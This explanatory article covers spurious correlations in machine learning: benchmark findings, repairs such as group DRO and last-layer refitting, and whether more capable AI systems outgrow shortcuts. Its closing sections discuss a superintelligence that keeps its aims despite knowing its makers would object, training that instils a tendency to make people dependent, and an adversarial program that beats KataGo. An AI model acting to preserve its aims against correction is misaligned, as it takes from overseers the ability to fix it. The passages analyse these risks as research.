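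Outside testing also needs correct labels from the new site, and a drop in accuracy does not identify its cause. The scanners may differ, or the patients may be sicker. A model can also do well on one outside test and badly on another. HANS, for example, is a test set of sentence pairs in which one sentence often does not follow from the other even though they share many words. BERT scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs but about 52% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's.

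### Accuracy on the line

For some years, tests on shifted data seemed reassuring. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on data like their training data and on shifted data. When they plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy, the points fell close to a rising line. This held for satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and variants of two standard image collections, among others, and across different network designs, training times and amounts of data. The link was weaker in some cases, including a set of tissue slides from several hospitals.

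The formal statement uses a stretched scale, because a gain from 98% to 99% halves the errors while a gain from 50% to 51% barely changes them. With $\Phi^{-1}$ as the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, accuracy on the line means that some positive slope $a$ and small tolerance $\epsilon$ satisfy

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon$$

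for every model $f$ in the comparison. All the models may still lose accuracy after the shift. The claim concerns their ranking: the better model at home is usually the better one elsewhere.

Many researchers took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. They reasoned that if models gained in-distribution accuracy by using cues that fail elsewhere, the line should slope downwards, or the points should at least stop falling close to a line. On this view, developers could concentrate on in-distribution accuracy and expect out-of-distribution accuracy to improve with it.

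Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a rising line suggests a flaw in the benchmark and shouldn't be taken as evidence of robustness. If a benchmark trains models on cows in one country's pastures and tests them on cows in another's, grass still goes with cows, so a model that uses grass gains accuracy in both places. The line rises because this shift left the cue intact, and another shift might break it. The researchers derived the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a spurious cue, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined had the rising line, so they judged those benchmarks unsuitable for testing this kind of robustness. They recommended looking for events that break correlations naturally, such as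 a pandemic.

This is a strong argument against treating a rising line as proof that a model uses no shortcuts. It is less informative about how often harmful shifts happen. If a data set counts as a test only when the line disappears, no collection of such tests can show that the problem is rare. A developer still has to ask whether the cue is likely to fail where the model will be used.

A negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't prove that models rely on a shortcut either, because shortcuts are one of several possible causes. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

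### Failures inside a good average

A rising line for the whole test set can also hide a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts directly. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and recorded which outside examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of $S$ examples on which ordinary accuracy and outside accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible:

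$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{out}}^{\,s}\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if example $j$ is in the subset and 0 if not. The correlation is across models and ranges from −1 to 1. For each data set, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Outside data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
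|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one outside hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects, from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, another outside hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife, from another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
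| Objects, as sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The 1,800 chest X-ray models were trained on four public collections and tested on images from a fifth. Over all the outside images the correlation was 0.86, a clear case of accuracy on the line, but on 55,000 selected images it was −0.60. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients whose X-rays showed an enlarged central chest. The selected images also differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible. The devices may have served as a cue, as chest drains did in earlier work, but the study did not show this.

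A model can do worse on three-quarters of the images and still have the higher total if its losses there are small and its gains on the rest are large. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, model A is right on 46 of the 77 in the reversed subset and 21 of the other 23, while model B is right on 48 and 14. Model A is right on more patients overall, 67 to 62, but it is the worse choice for the 77 in the reversed subset.

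Because a search over tens of thousands of images could always find some that fit the desired pattern, the researchers chose the subset with one set of models and measured the correlation with others. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two sets came from different families of network. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and almost disappeared in the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected images were not just the hardest ones. These checks make it likely that the reversal is real for models of this kind, but they don't identify the cue. For tissue slides, nobody has a good description of what the selected images share.

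Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model with the best average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. This is possible but not necessarily typical. A correlation of −0.3 means models with better averages tend to do somewhat worse on those examples, but the top model need not come last.

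Salaudeen and colleagues also tested image-text models that had no specific training for these tasks. The correlations on the selected images stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warned against reading this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included all of these public images, or may have been equally unlike both sets.

A hospital with a single purchased model can't repeat this search, which needs hundreds of trained models and labeled outside images. It can still break down its own results by condition, visible devices and type of patient.

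### Sentence patterns in language models

Large language models answer questions on almost any subject, so the cues worth testing are harder to list. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied one that few people would think of, a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If questions about geography often share one sequence in training, a model may learn to treat that sequence as a sign of geography. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has a similar sequence.

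To test this in a controlled experiment, the researchers took pairs of linked names from Wikipedia, such as a city and its country, and wrote one sentence pattern for each type of link. The wording was neutral, so only the pattern indicated the subject area. They trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on these sentences, then asked it to complete the same pairs in the trained pattern and in a pattern from another subject area. They also varied the words. The results for the largest version, with 13 billion parameters, were as follows:

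| Wording | Trained pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

If the model had simply memorised that Paris goes with France, the second column should be about as high as the first. Antonyms reversed the meaning of the sentence but kept its pattern, and accuracy barely changed. Random words lowered accuracy sharply, so the pattern alone was not enough here, despite the opening example. When the pattern changed, the smaller versions, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, lost 51 and 41 percentage points, compared with 54 for the largest, so size did not help within this range. However, the training data tied every subject to exactly one pattern, and ordinary text is far more varied.

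Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same reliance in finished models, using instructions from a public training collection. When the task was to judge the sentiment of short messages and the instructions used synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85% in familiar patterns to 48% in others, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. This evidence is weaker, partly because the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly in its original wording. Some of the gap would appear even if patterns had no link to subjects, because a model that got a question right is likely to get a reworded version right too. Several of the scores for the smaller GPT-4o mini are exact eighths, which suggests very few test questions. The researchers could confirm only for OLMo-2 that the instructions had been in the training data, and they did not test models that reason before answering.

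The same search can be applied to the data that shape a model's style. Developers often train language models with a second model that scores answers according to people's preferences. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery part of UNMASK on a benchmark of such preferences and found that features like length, headers and list formatting correlated with which answer people preferred. They had no scoring model to test, so these features remain suspected cues until someone edits the formatting alone and measures whether the scores change.

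## Repairs, and what they show the network had already learned

Once developers know which cue a model uses, they can try to stop the model from using it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts most published repairs into three groups, according to whether they change the data, the network's internal representation or the training strategy. Many repairs need information that an ordinary training set lacks, such as which examples go against the cue or where each example came from, so the choice of repair depends heavily on what the developers know about their data.

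### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. If group $g$ has $n_g$ training examples, the objective is

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

In Waterbirds, the few images of waterbirds on land barely affect the average loss that ERM minimises. Group DRO instead minimises the highest average loss among the four groups, so these images determine the whole objective whenever their group does worst.

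Always training on the group that currently has the highest loss can make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore gave each group a weight $q_g$. At each step, the algorithm draws an example and multiplies its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on that example. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and takes the usual gradient step, scaled by $q_g$. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than under ERM.

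Group DRO barely helps a network that memorises its training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On CelebA, fully trained networks scored 41.1% on their worst group under both ERM and group DRO. The experimenters had to prevent memorisation by stopping training early or adding a strong penalty on large weights. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3% under ERM and 84.6% under group DRO.

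A low training loss is also less reliable in a small group, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C=2$, the best value they found for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%. After a wider search over training settings, it reached 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ERM after a similar search. Average accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for ERM.

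A simpler method samples all groups equally often. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds but 64.8% on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, slightly below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%. Equal sampling can overemphasise a rare group that is easy to fit, whereas group DRO reduces a group's relative weight once its loss is low. Both methods need a group label for every training example, but not for the inputs the model receives in deployment.

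### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't require anyone to name the spurious cue, but it does need training data from several known environments, such as hospitals or countries, in which the cue's reliability differs. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with cows and camels. Suppose the two animals are equally common, and that 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand in one country's pictures, compared with 90% of each in another's. An animal on grass is then a cow with a probability of 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No single classifier that relies on the background can minimise its loss in both countries, because the best level of confidence is higher in the second, but one that relies on the animal's shape can. Developers who pool and shuffle their pictures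 discard this difference between the countries.

To state this formally, split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. With $R^e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

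ERM has the same sum without the constraint. Because the constrained problem is hard to solve, the practical version fixes $w$ at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

The penalty is large when scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would quickly change the loss in some environment. It is large for the background classifier because no single level of confidence is right for both countries. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much predictive power the developer gives up for consistency.

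Minimising the loss on the worst environment would not have the same effect, because grass predicts cows in both countries and the model would still use it. Group DRO avoids this problem on Waterbirds because, in two of the dataset's groups, the background points to the wrong answer in every picture.

In later tests, IRM often did no better than ERM, despite its theoretical appeal. Delzer and Bender cite several independent benchmarks of repairs, and in some of them plain ERM could match or beat the leading methods. Two of IRM's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, wrote one of these benchmarks.

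The formula suggests some reasons. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any environment, and rescaling its outputs hardly changes that, so the penalty almost disappears whatever features the network uses. IRM also can't detect a spurious cue that is equally reliable in every training environment, as chest drains might be across hospitals. Ye and colleagues describe several successors, including EIIL, which infers the environments when nobody has recorded them.

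### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, left almost the whole network as it was. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear: it multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results to score each possible answer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, replaces only these weights:

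1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Take examples that the network did not train on and label their groups. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
3. Run these examples through the network and record the features that enter the last layer.
4. Discard the last layer and fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, from the recorded features to the right answers. Add a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
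5. Repeat this with other random balanced subsets (the paper used ten in all) and average the weights.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| | ERM | Group DRO | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA, hair colour | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
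| MNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Refitting one layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the four data sets, and it needed group labels only for the held-out examples. Reusing training examples for the refit worked less well.

Refitting the last layer cannot do everything that full retraining can. Image networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. A standard network chose shape in 21.4% of such cases. Refitting its last layer on pictures without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on those pictures chose shape in 81.4%.

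### What the network had encoded

The refit changes nothing before the last layer, so the features it uses to recognise birds must already have been there. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds in which background and bird matched in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures. On ordinary test pictures, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4% as the correlation rose. On birds against a plain grey background, all three networks scored about 94%, including the one that had never seen a waterbird on land.

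Those networks had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, which may have supplied the bird features. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined pictures like the ones Shah and colleagues used, with an easy handwritten digit above and something harder below. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every picture in their worst group wrong. But a logistic regression on their final features could still identify the lower half with high accuracy when it showed a harder pair of digits or a coat or dress, though it was much less accurate for a car or truck. When the digit matched in only 99% of the training pictures, the lower half could be identified in all three versions.

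Shah and colleagues' work on simplicity bias had shown that networks can ignore a complex feature when making predictions, but Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the same networks often encode it anyway. They also cite follow-up work which found that features from ERM are highly competitive with features from group DRO. Many failures of this kind come mainly from how the last layer weights the features.

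### Encoded information and used information

It is tempting to conclude that the network knew the bird was a waterbird and said otherwise. A small invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Let $z_{\text{bird}}$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let $z_{\text{back}}$ be $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. Two networks compute both features, but their last layers differ:

$$s_A = z_{\text{bird}} + 2z_{\text{back}} \qquad\qquad s_B = 2z_{\text{back}}$$

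A positive score means "waterbird". For a waterbird on land, network A scores $1-2=-1$ and network B scores $-2$, so both answer "landbird". Refitting the last layer on balanced data repairs both, because $z_{\text{bird}}$ is available in both. Before the refit, the background outweighed the bird in network A's score, while the bird had no influence on network B's.

Networks A and B can be distinguished by editing a picture, though not by the refit. Replacing the waterbird with a landbird on the same background lowers A's score from $-1$ to $-3$ and leaves B's at $-2$. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores for a whole picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which fits network A. The networks that got every picture in their worst group wrong were closer to network B. In that group, the lower half of the picture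 never changed their answer, although a new classifier could often identify it from their features.

Information is encoded if some classifier can recover it from the network's activations, and used if changing it inside the network would change the output. Knowledge in the ordinary sense requires more than encoding, because a person who knows that a bird is a gull can normally say so, act on it and draw conclusions from it. A radiologist can find pneumonia in an X-ray film, but the film doesn't know that the patient has it. The refit also adds information from outside the network, because the new layer learns which features matter from balanced, correctly labeled examples. The original network may have had no process that turned those features into an answer.

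A successful refit rules out the explanation that the network failed to learn the core feature at all. It does not show that the network had knowledge its outputs didn't reflect.

A failed refit is even less conclusive. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted a new classifier to selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. The information may also be present in a form that no linear classifier can extract, or the balanced set may be too small for the refit to find it.

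### The repairs under harder conditions

Most of the good results above come from data with many labeled exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five repairs on data with very few. They built two versions of four image tasks, each with 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures. Each minority group had eight of the training pictures and two of the validation pictures. A fifth task, judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, came from real medical data and had 93 training pictures in its smallest group. For each task version, every repair started from the same network trained with ERM.

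The repairs included group DRO and last-layer retraining but not IRM. The others grew out of methods for explaining a network's decisions. One of them, RR-ClArC, finds the direction in the network's activations that encodes the cue and penalises the network for responding to it. Another, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It edits each picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit probably altered only the cue, and CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label.

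The table gives worst-group accuracy for each task. For every task except the follicles, it uses the version in which the cue matched the label in 98% of the examples in each class. The researchers supplied correct group labels to the methods that need them.

| Task (cue) | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
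| Smiling (strength of a watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (colour cast of the hospital) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Follicle maturity (follicle size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD was the most consistent method, with the best mean accuracy across the four groups in six of the nine data sets. It failed on the other version of the tissue task, where it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. The researchers could not work out why CFKD failed, partly because judging the edited tissue pictures takes expert knowledge.

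The ranking partly reflects how much help each method received. CFKD's teacher, a network trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert and judged four edits of each training and validation picture, or about 4,000 edits per task in the smaller data sets. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training pictures, against its inventors' advice. In most of these tasks, the network already classified all 32 pictures in the balanced set correctly, so retraining had almost no loss left to reduce. On the follicles, where the network initially classified only 81.6% of the balanced set correctly, last-layer retraining gave the best worst-group result of any method. The study is therefore good evidence that last-layer retraining works poorly without fresh exceptions, but weak evidence against it when developers have them.

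Delzer and Bender also tried to infer missing group labels with the map-clustering tool, Spectral Relevance Analysis, but they obtained usable labels for only five of the nine data sets and usually had to draw the clusters by hand. On the smiling task, only 6 of the 30 pictures assigned to one minority group belonged there. On the second tissue task, group DRO's worst-group accuracy with inferred labels was 38.6%, about half its accuracy with correct labels and lower than with no repair.

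Yet on the smiling task, group DRO scored 4.8% with correct labels and 40.8% with the poor ones, probably because of chance in model selection. With only two validation pictures in a minority group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a bad model can easily look better than a good one.

### Choosing a repair

Refitting the last layer is usually the best repair to try first, because it takes minutes and shows whether the core feature is recoverable. It needs held-out examples with group labels, including some in which the cue and the answer disagree. Dozens of examples per group is a more realistic minimum than eight.

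If the worst group still lags far behind after the refit and every training example has a group label, group DRO can retrain the whole network. It needs strong regularisation or early stopping to prevent memorisation. If the training examples have no group labels, Just Train Twice is an option. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, which it treats as likely exceptions. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, though it still needed group labels in the validation set for tuning.

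IRM makes sense when developers know where each example came from and expect the cue's reliability to vary between sources. They should compare it with a well-tuned ERM model before relying on it. If the data contain no exceptions to the correlation, neither group DRO nor last-layer retraining can work as designed, because some groups are empty. Developers then have to collect exceptions or create them by editing, as CFKD does, with an expert to check the results.

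Developers also need to decide in advance how much average accuracy they will give up. On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer lowered average accuracy by almost four points and raised worst-group accuracy by 18.

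## Do more capable systems stop making these errors?

Developers need group labels, edited pictures and new exceptions, all of which take human effort, because the network does not drop the shortcut by itself. Many people who study the risks of AI expect sufficiently capable systems to stop relying on shortcuts on their own, which would make confusion a problem only for weak models. Someone who believes this will suspect a bad goal when a strong model does harm, and may never check whether the model misread its situation.

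### The argument that they do

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Shortcuts cost performance, and developers compete on performance, so they find these errors and remove them.
2. Very broad training data contain exceptions to most cues. A model that has seen cows on beaches, in barns and in paintings gains little from detecting grass.
3. A capable model can notice that its situation has changed and work out what its instructions meant.
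4. Advanced systems will therefore seldom do harm through misunderstanding, and the remaining danger lies in what they aim at.

An early form of this argument, from 2013, became known by the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". It was a response to people who found the usual disaster stories silly because a machine that took "maximise human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be too muddled about everything else to become powerful. According to the argument, a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at almost every mental task, would indeed understand a wish better than the person who made it. But programmers have to choose its aims before it can understand what they meant. Once it does understand, it judges any proposed change to its aims by the aims it already has, so knowing that its makers would be horrified gives it no reason to stop.

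Critics have pointed out that this version assumes programmers write the aims in code, which nobody does with a large language model. A recent version looks instead at what a model learns in training. Suppose a model has learned the spurious rule that answers to logarithm problems start with the digit 2. If it uses a wrong logarithm while simulating a suspension bridge, its figures will disagree or the simulated bridge will behave absurdly. The model can then trace the mistake and ignore the rule next time. Suppose instead that training meant to instil kindness has also given the model a tendency to make people dependent on it. This tendency doesn't cause any calculation to fail, and if the model examines it, it will judge it by its current values, which include the tendency itself.

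People show the same asymmetry. They evolved a rush of adrenaline that helps when facing a tiger but hurts in a maths exam, so they try to calm themselves before the exam. They also evolved a desire for sex, which once reliably led to children. Now they can use condoms to prevent pregnancy, and they feel no need to change the desire so that it serves reproduction again.

Training also improves reasoning more reliably than it instills a particular set of values, because nearly any task rewards better reasoning, even if its designers misunderstood what it would teach, while those values are rewarded only by a carefully designed task.

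The logarithm example is a convincing account of how a capable model could lose a bad rule, but it requires that the wrong answer cause a failure the model can detect, and that the model get another try before the error does damage. A simulated bridge meets both conditions, but a single command on a live computer system may meet neither. In several incidents in 2026, strong models still misjudged the situation they were in.

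### Where the premises are weak

Developers remove the errors they can measure, but a good average score can hide poor performance on one group, as it did in Waterbirds, and some work has no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do the research meant to make their successors safe. It argues that the results could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if the agents don't sabotage the work or openly fail to find a solution. Much of this research is hard to supervise and has no clear test of success, so the team could be wrongly confident that the next system is safe.

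This argument is about a future programme and has no measurements to support it, but it points to a serious gap in the first premise. Competition pushes developers to fix mistakes that customers and test scores reveal, but puts much less pressure on them to fix mistakes that nobody can recognise.

The conclusion that advanced systems are not confused about causes can also be made true by definition. Supporters of the main objection to it, which concerns hidden causes, conceded in discussion that a system with general human-level intelligence would almost by definition not be confused about them. But if "advanced" means "not confused", we learn nothing about a particular model that writes good software and has just deleted the wrong database. To test the conclusion, we need a separate measure of how advanced a system is, such as its win rate, its test scores or the length of the tasks it completes.

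*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment in the same discussion, takes a more moderate position that avoids this problem. It accepts that even a superintelligence will sometimes generalise wrongly, because new inventions keep changing the world it acts in. People who put lead in petrol made this kind of error. A superintelligence might make one about human consciousness, which it may have no direct way to observe. The comment treats such errors as a minor danger compared with the other ways a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. This claim is only about relative danger, and it does not rule out serious confusion in any system short of superintelligence.

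### Shorts and ice cream

The scaling hypothesis is the view that larger networks trained on more data by simple methods will become generally competent. The main objection, which dates from 2022, is that such training leaves models causally confused, meaning wrong about what causes what.

Its example is a person who tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines. A model sees the clothes and the purchases but never the weather. On sunny days when the person wears shorts, they buy ice cream 90% of the time. On other days when they wear shorts, they buy it 25% of the time. If $s$ is the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny, the relation that the model can learn is

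$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.90\,s + 0.25\,(1-s)$$

If 80% of shorts-wearing days in the training data are sunny, the model learns a rate of $0.72 + 0.05 = 77\%$. If it is then used in a place where only 20% of them are sunny, the true rate is $0.18 + 0.20 = 38\%$. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a model that keeps predicting 77% there does worse than one that always predicts 50%.

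More data from the first place only brings the estimate closer to 77%. If we add data from the second place, with equal numbers of shorts-wearing days from each, the pooled rate is 57.5%, which is too low for the first place and too high for the second. To be right in the second place, the model needs training data with the same share of sunny days as that place, or a label showing where each example came from.

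This weakens the second premise, that broad data contain exceptions to most cues. In the training data here, 23% of shorts-wearing days in the sunny place are exceptions, with no ice cream. But the model can't learn from them when the cue is unreliable, because none of its inputs distinguishes those days from the others.

The error can get worse when someone acts on the prediction. Suppose an ice-cream seller asks the model how to increase sales. Suppose also that people buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days, whatever they wear. If 30% of days are sunny, they buy it on 44.5% of days. A model that treats the 77% purchase rate on shorts days as an effect of shorts would recommend giving shorts away and predict sales on 77% of days. After the giveaway, everyone wears shorts in all weather, but sales stay at 44.5%. The giveaway breaks the link between shorts and sun, so the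 advice fails even in the town where the data came from.

Language models can make a version of this error when they write. They learn from text by people who often knew more than the text reveals. If a model makes a mistake early in an answer, it may treat its own sentence as evidence of what a knowledgeable author believed, and continue from there. To avoid this, it would have to treat the sentence as its own output, which carries no new information about the world.

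The people who made this objection didn't claim that scaling would fail. They thought causal confusion was least likely to stop models from becoming highly competent, somewhat more likely to stop them from understanding human concepts, and most likely to stop them from reasoning with those concepts. They were least sure about fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run. Fine-tuning might remove the confusion, or it might only teach the model the 38% figure that holds in its new surroundings, so that it fails again when those surroundings change.

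### Can the model work out the hidden cause?

One reply, made in the *OOD misgeneralisation* comment, is that a deep network can infer what it can't observe by forming an internal variable that stands for some common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. A small extension of the example shows how this could help. Suppose the model has learned from its training data that there are two equally common kinds of place, and that the rate of ice cream on shorts-wearing days is 77% in one and 38% in the other, which is cloudier. It then gets data on ten shorts-wearing days from an unfamiliar place, with ice cream on four of them. If the days are independent, this result is about 23 times as likely in the cloudy kind of place. The model should give the cloudy kind a probability of about 96%, and its next prediction should be about 40%, close to the true 38%.

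This worked without anyone labeling the places, so broad data can sometimes be enough for models that read a long context before they answer. But the model still needs several observations first, and its training data must keep the days from each place together. If developers shuffle the days, as they did with the pictures of cows and camels, the model has no record from which to infer the place.

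Inferring the hidden variable also doesn't reveal what an action would do. Gregor Mendel inferred that something inside pea plants passed on their traits, but he couldn't alter it. Supporters of the objection added that a model may infer several hidden causes that fit fixed data equally well, and that choosing between them requires labels or experiments.

Another reply is that the model can learn about causes from text. Its training data includes textbooks that explain how the moon causes tides and tiny organisms cause mould, along with many warnings that correlation is not causation. Most people also learned science this way and did very few experiments. A model trained on text about why people buy ice cream could predict that giving away shorts won't increase the seller's sales, even if shorts and sales are correlated in its data.

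Current language models support this reply, since they explain confounding fluently. But sceptics worried that models might not use such knowledge reliably in unfamiliar cases. A model can learn both the true cause and the spurious cue, because both help it predict text. Shaib and colleagues' models, for instance, had learned which country each city belonged to but still relied on familiar sentence patterns.

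A more theoretical form of the reply is that large models compress their data and that false causal rules compress badly, but the second claim is true only of some data. Where it is true, a model that compresses more should discard the link from shorts to ice cream and keep the link from sun to both. Sagawa and colleagues' work on memorised exceptions showed that the most compact rule isn't always the causal one.

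Another reply is that developers can train models by having them act. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* connects causal confusion with signs that larger models trained only on text were improving less than people had hoped, and argues that developers were scaling the wrong thing. A model that predicts a fixed collection of text learns $P(X \mid Y)$, the probability of $X$ given that it has observed $Y$. But to act well, it needs $P(X \mid do(A))$, the probability of $X$ if it takes action $A$. Developers have since moved in this direction. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, learn through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and receive a reward for success.

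Some evidence suggests that scale helps even without this. Player2, a developer of AI for games, found that causal confusion fell in deeper networks with more data, in both a toy experiment and a larger one, according to readers' comments on its blog. One reader asked how the company had defined its causality score, which matters because a score based on familiar games could improve while causal confusion persisted in new ones.

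### Animals on the wrong background

Image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions from hundreds of millions of pairs on the web, are a good test of the claim about broad data. The first ones lost much less accuracy than older networks on several standard image tests of distribution shift, which suggested that varied training data had fixed much of the problem.

In 2024, Qizhou Wang, Yong Lin and colleagues pointed out that researchers had built those tests around the mistakes of older networks, which were trained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs. A model trained on web data might rely on other cues. They therefore sorted animal photographs by background and looked for pairs of backgrounds where an image-text model was much less accurate on one than on the other. One such model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow and about 71% of those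 on grass. The same changes of background also lowered the accuracy of image-text models with other designs and training data, but had little effect on the ImageNet networks.

The size of these drops is not typical, because the researchers selected pairs on which a model did badly. The comparison between the two families of model is more informative. Training on broad data had made models rely less on the cues in one collection of photographs but had taught them the cues in another. Wang and colleagues also found that larger networks and more carefully chosen data reduced the drop, so capability did help.

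### Superhuman players that lose

The best Go programs play far better than any human, so they are capable by any reasonable outside standard. They also learn by acting. KataGo, one of the strongest, improved by playing enormous numbers of games against itself and learning from the results, so no hidden factor like the weather kept it from learning the consequences of its moves.

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though human amateurs could beat it. Its most effective method was to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur later learned the method and used it to beat top programs without computer help during the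 game.

KataGo presumably evaluates the safety of a group with a rule that works for the shapes that arise in self-play but fails when the stones form a closed loop. Nobody has isolated that rule as cleanly as the reliance on background in Waterbirds, but this is still an out-of-distribution failure. A wrong goal is an implausible explanation, since KataGo was trained to win and lost because it evaluated the position incorrectly.

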